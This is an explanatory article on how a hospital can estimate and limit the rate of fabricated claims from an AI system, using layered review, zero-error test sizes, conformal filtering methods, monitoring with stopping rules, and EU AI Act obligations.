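Suppose a system writes 200,000 claims a month and fabricates 0.5% of them. An automatic checker catches 90% of the fabrications, and a human reviewer then catches 60% of the rest. These rates are assumptions chosen to show how the layers combine. Only the reviewer's rate is different in the last column.

| | Reviewer catches 60% of what the checker missed | Reviewer catches 20% |
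|---|---|---|
| Fabricated claims | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Left after the checker | 100 | 100 |
| Left after the reviewer | 40 | 80 |
| Residual error | 0.02% | 0.04% |

The same reviewer can catch 60% of fabrications in a test but only 20% of those that reach her in the real system. Suppose she is tested on 1,000 fabrications and catches 580 of the 900 that the checker also catches, but only 20 of the 100 that it misses. In the real system, the checker removes the 900 first, so she sees only the other 100 and catches 20 of them. Multiplying the published miss rates of the checker and the reviewer gives the share of fabrications that get past both only if the two fail independently.

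There are good reasons to doubt that they do. A plausible dose that is slightly wrong is hard for both to catch, and a reviewer may relax if she knows software has already checked the text. Ansari and Agrahari found a similar problem between a search and the check that follows it. When they gave models only one retrieved passage, their uncertainty score tended to work worse in samples with more unsupported answers (a correlation of −0.81), where the search had failed more often.

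The hospital can test for this with planted errors by discarding those the checker catches and mixing only the rest into the reviewer's ordinary work. With 1,000 planted errors and a checker that catches 90%, the reviewer would see about 100. If she caught 60 of them, her true catch rate would probably lie between 50% and 70%.

### What a clean test can prove

A test with no errors in n independent cases shows, with 95% confidence, that the system's true error rate is below about 3/n. This is because the chance of no errors at a true rate of p is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 5% when p is 3/n. To show that its rate is below 0.1%, the hospital needs about 3,000 dose claims with no errors, or about 4,700 if it allows one error. It should fix the number in advance, because testing until the result looks good gives less than 95% confidence.

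A system has to be much better than the limit to pass reliably. A system with a true error rate of 0.05%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 cases without an error. At 0.01%, the chance is 74%.

The calculation also assumes that the cases are independent and come from real use. Sixty documents with 50 claims each do not provide 3,000 independent cases, so testing one claim per document is safer. Questions a developer wrote for a demonstration will probably lack the misspelled drug names and incomplete records that doctors give the system.

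Graders must also notice the errors. If they miss one error in five, 3,000 cases with no detected errors support an upper limit of only 0.125% on the error rate. Fan and colleagues' annotators needed five minutes per claim, so grading 3,000 claims at that pace would take 250 hours.

AI graders are much cheaper than human graders. Do Rosario and colleagues spent less than $900 on model calls to collect and grade about 12,000 short answers, using three AI judges and an answer key. Each judge came from the same model family as one of the systems under test, which could have biased its grading. In earlier trial runs, the GPT judge's vote tipped the result in favour of an OpenAI product in only 1 of 544 gradings, but the researchers did not report the same check for the Gemini judge. A rehearsal before the main test exposed five faults in their software, one of which would have scored every refusal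 as a wrong answer. A hospital that uses AI graders should have people regrade a sample.

Even a well-run test provides little evidence about rare cases. If 1% of the hospital's doses are for children with kidney disease, a sample of 3,000 doses contains about 30 for these children. If the test finds no errors in those 30, the deployer can conclude only that the error rate for these children is below about 10%.

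### Guarantees for short answers

The tests above measure a finished system. Conformal methods instead use questions with known answers, called a calibration set, to choose a threshold that keeps errors below a target. They require no assumption about how the model works, but new questions must be exchangeable with the calibration questions, meaning that someone who saw them all in random order could not tell which were new.

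Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, apply this to the decision whether to answer:

1. The deployer collects n questions with known answers.
2. The model answers each question several times. The program picks the answer that agrees with the most others and uses the number of agreements as its score.
3. For each possible threshold, the program counts the wrong answers that score high enough to get through. Refusals do not count as errors.
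4. It chooses the lowest threshold at which (wrong answers + 1) ÷ (n + 1) is no higher than the target.

With 999 questions and a target of 2%, the threshold may let through up to 19 wrong answers. Adding 1, in case the next question also produces an error, gives 20 errors in 1,000 questions, which is 2%.

The guarantee is that, on average, the system will answer no more than 2% of all questions wrongly. It does not limit selective error, the share of the system's answers that are wrong. If the system answered only 10% of questions, a fifth of its answers could be wrong without breaking the guarantee. The average is also taken over possible sets of calibration questions, so an unlucky set can produce a threshold that lets through more than 2%. A deployer who wants 95% confidence in one particular threshold needs a wider margin. With 999 calibration questions, a simple confidence interval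 adds 3.9 percentage points to the measured error rate, so the deployer cannot use it to certify a 2% target.

Like other agreement checks, this one misses errors that the model repeats every time. If the model makes such errors on 5% of questions, the only threshold that can meet a 2% target is one that declines every question, which would satisfy the guarantee but make the system useless.

### Guarantees for longer answers

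*Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) describes a method for filtering answers that contain many claims. A program splits each answer into claims, scores them and deletes those below a threshold. To set the threshold, people mark the claims in a calibration set of answers as true or false. For each of these answers, the program finds the lowest threshold at which every remaining claim is true. It then sorts these thresholds and picks one based on the target. With 99 calibration answers and a target of 90% of answers having no false claims, it uses the 90th lowest.

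This works for the same reason as the Good–Turing estimate. A new answer is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so there is a 90% chance that its safe threshold is no higher than the one the program chose. The guarantee covers the whole answer, so the risk of error does not add up across its claims. But with n labelled answers, the target error rate cannot go below 1/(n + 1), so a deployer who wants 99.9% of answers to be error-free needs at least 999 labelled answers.

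Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4 with 50 hand-labelled answers from each of three sets of questions. It raised the share of biographies without a false claim from at most 30% to about 80%, but removed about half of the claims. One filtered biography of a Canadian journalist kept his career but lost his date of birth and award nominations. About one in five biographies would still contain an error, which is far too many for a hospital. The calibration sets were small, and the share of correct answers had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across them.

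Stricter targets remove more text. In *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024) filtered claims from GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers to medical questions. At a 90% target, Mohri and Hashimoto's scoring method kept 24% of the claims on average, and a better combination of scores kept 39%. For a question about how often people need a shingles vaccine, the 90% target removed nearly the whole answer.

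Cherian and colleagues therefore tried keeping most of the text and attaching a probability to it. The shingles answer kept almost all of its text and was given a 63% chance of containing no false claim. Across the medical questions, the stated probabilities ranged from 50% to 85% and matched well the measured rates of answers with no false claim. A hospital could use these probabilities to decide what a doctor should check first, but they are too low to justify releasing answers unchecked. The labels behind them may also contain mistakes, which would carry over to the conformal guarantee, because a model labelled a claim false when it found no support for it in a reference answer, and other models had written many of those references.

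Under conformal factuality guarantees, an empty answer counts as correct. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that high factuality targets often produced empty or uninformative answers, even when the model had a suitable document to work from. The paper recommends reporting how often any text remains after filtering and whether it still answers the question.

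Newer methods try to keep more of the answer. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) steers the model towards answers whose claims score well instead of deleting claims afterwards, and reports more useful answers at the same target, especially when claims depend on one another. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) combines scores from several models and keeps substantially more claims than earlier methods.

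### Rare cases and changed questions

An average guarantee can hide a high error rate in a small group. Cherian and colleagues filtered biographies of people on Wikipedia and grouped them by page views. With a single threshold for everyone, the error rate was higher for obscure people. Those with fewer than 100 views in a month made up only 1.5% of the sample, so even if half of their biographies had missed the target, this would have added only 0.75 percentage points to the average. The guarantee is therefore weakest where a deployer most needs it, on facts that rarely appear in training data, because a model is most likely to fabricate those.

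*Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) describes the same imbalance between easy and hard prompts. No method can guarantee the target for every individual question without strong assumptions. A deployer can instead name groups in advance, such as children or patients with rare diseases, and require the target to hold in each. Cherian and colleagues' version did this for the Wikipedia groups, which required deleting more claims about obscure people.

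Dividing a small dataset into groups and calibrating each one separately can make a conformal method miss its target more often. *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026) tested predictions of how Alzheimer's disease progresses, which involve no language model. One standard conformal method missed its target in 44% of high-risk subgroups, and a version that calibrated each subgroup separately missed it in 71%. Because of the 1/(n + 1) limit, a 1% target also needs at least 99 labelled cases in every group that the deployer calibrates separately.

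The guarantee can also fail when the questions or the model change. Chen and colleagues set thresholds using claims written by GPT-4 and applied them to the output of a smaller model, Qwen3-4B. The share of error-free answers fell below the target, especially in mathematics. In another test, they replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims in new answers with plausible falsehoods, and factuality dropped sharply. Adding enough falsehoods to the calibration set restored the target, but many more answers were empty. With too few added, factuality stayed far below the target.

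A new model version, a new guideline or a new group of patients can immediately invalidate a hospital's threshold. The hospital then has to recalibrate before relying on that threshold again.

### Monitoring and conditions for stopping

After launch, the hospital should keep checking a random sample of what its system releases. Staff reports are not enough, because staff report only the errors they notice. The hospital should also sample rare and dangerous types of claim at a higher rate than the rest, because a proportional sample would include too few of them.

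The deployer also needs to set a stopping rule before the first error occurs, while nobody has a reason to explain it away. Suppose it checks 1,000 released doses each month against its limit of 0.1%. If the true error rate is at that limit, it should expect one error a month. Stopping at four errors would cause few false alarms, because four or more would occur by chance in only about 2% of months. If the true rate rose to 0.5%, the rule would catch the increase in the first month about 73% of the time. With a smaller sample, the deployer would take longer to detect the increase.

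The hospital should stop the system after some events without waiting for statistics, such as a single fabricated dose reaching a patient or an untested update to the model. Staff must also be able to do the work without the system, or the hospital will find it hard to switch it off.

Planted questions that have no answer, which Do Rosario and colleagues call "knowledge-gap canaries" in their test, can give earlier warning. Any answer counts as a failure, even a true one, so software can do the scoring without a medical expert. A hospital could regularly ask about a test patient's past reactions when the patient's record has no entry for reactions. It would need many such questions to detect small changes. With only 54 trials, the confidence interval around OpenAI's 22% failure rate ran from 13% to 35%.

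### When not to deploy

Sometimes the required error rate is too low to demonstrate. If a hospital could tolerate only one fatal error in a million claims, it would need to check about three million claims without finding a fatal error. If it cannot check that many, it should keep the model away from that decision or use a design whose safety does not depend on a measured error rate, such as software that copies values from a database and blocks any outside fixed limits.

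Checking can also take more staff time than the system saves. At five minutes per claim, reviewing 200,000 claims would take nearly 17,000 hours a month, the work of about 100 full-time staff. At ten seconds per claim it would take about 560 hours, but the hospital would have to measure how many errors reviewers catch at that speed. If they catch too few, or if filtering leaves too little text to be useful, the present process is the better choice. The hospital can decide separately for each type of claim, since a system may exceed the error budget for doses but easily meet the one for visiting hours.

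### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act leaves the acceptable error rate to the provider, the company that develops the system or has it developed. For high-risk systems, the European Commission's *Article 15* calls for an "appropriate" level of accuracy but sets no figure. Providers must state the level and the metrics behind it in the instructions for use. The European Commission's *Article 9* requires them to test the system before release against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" they defined in advance. According to VDE, a German engineering association, they may not put the system on the market if the remaining risk is unacceptable.

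The European Commission's *Article 26* also requires deployers to monitor the system, assign competent people to oversee it and keep its logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend its use.

These duties do not apply yet. An amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. That group includes systems for credit scoring and screening job applicants. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028, according to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation. A law firm's own research tool may fall into neither group.

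Technical standards are also late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. The others are still in development, so providers have no agreed European method for measuring the accuracy they will have to declare.

Medical device law separately covers some of these systems. The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to state the accuracy limits of diagnostic and measuring devices. The US Food and Drug Administration judges the evidence for each AI device against its intended use rather than setting a single accuracy figure. In both places, a hospital that wants an error rate for its own patients and questions will usually have to measure it.
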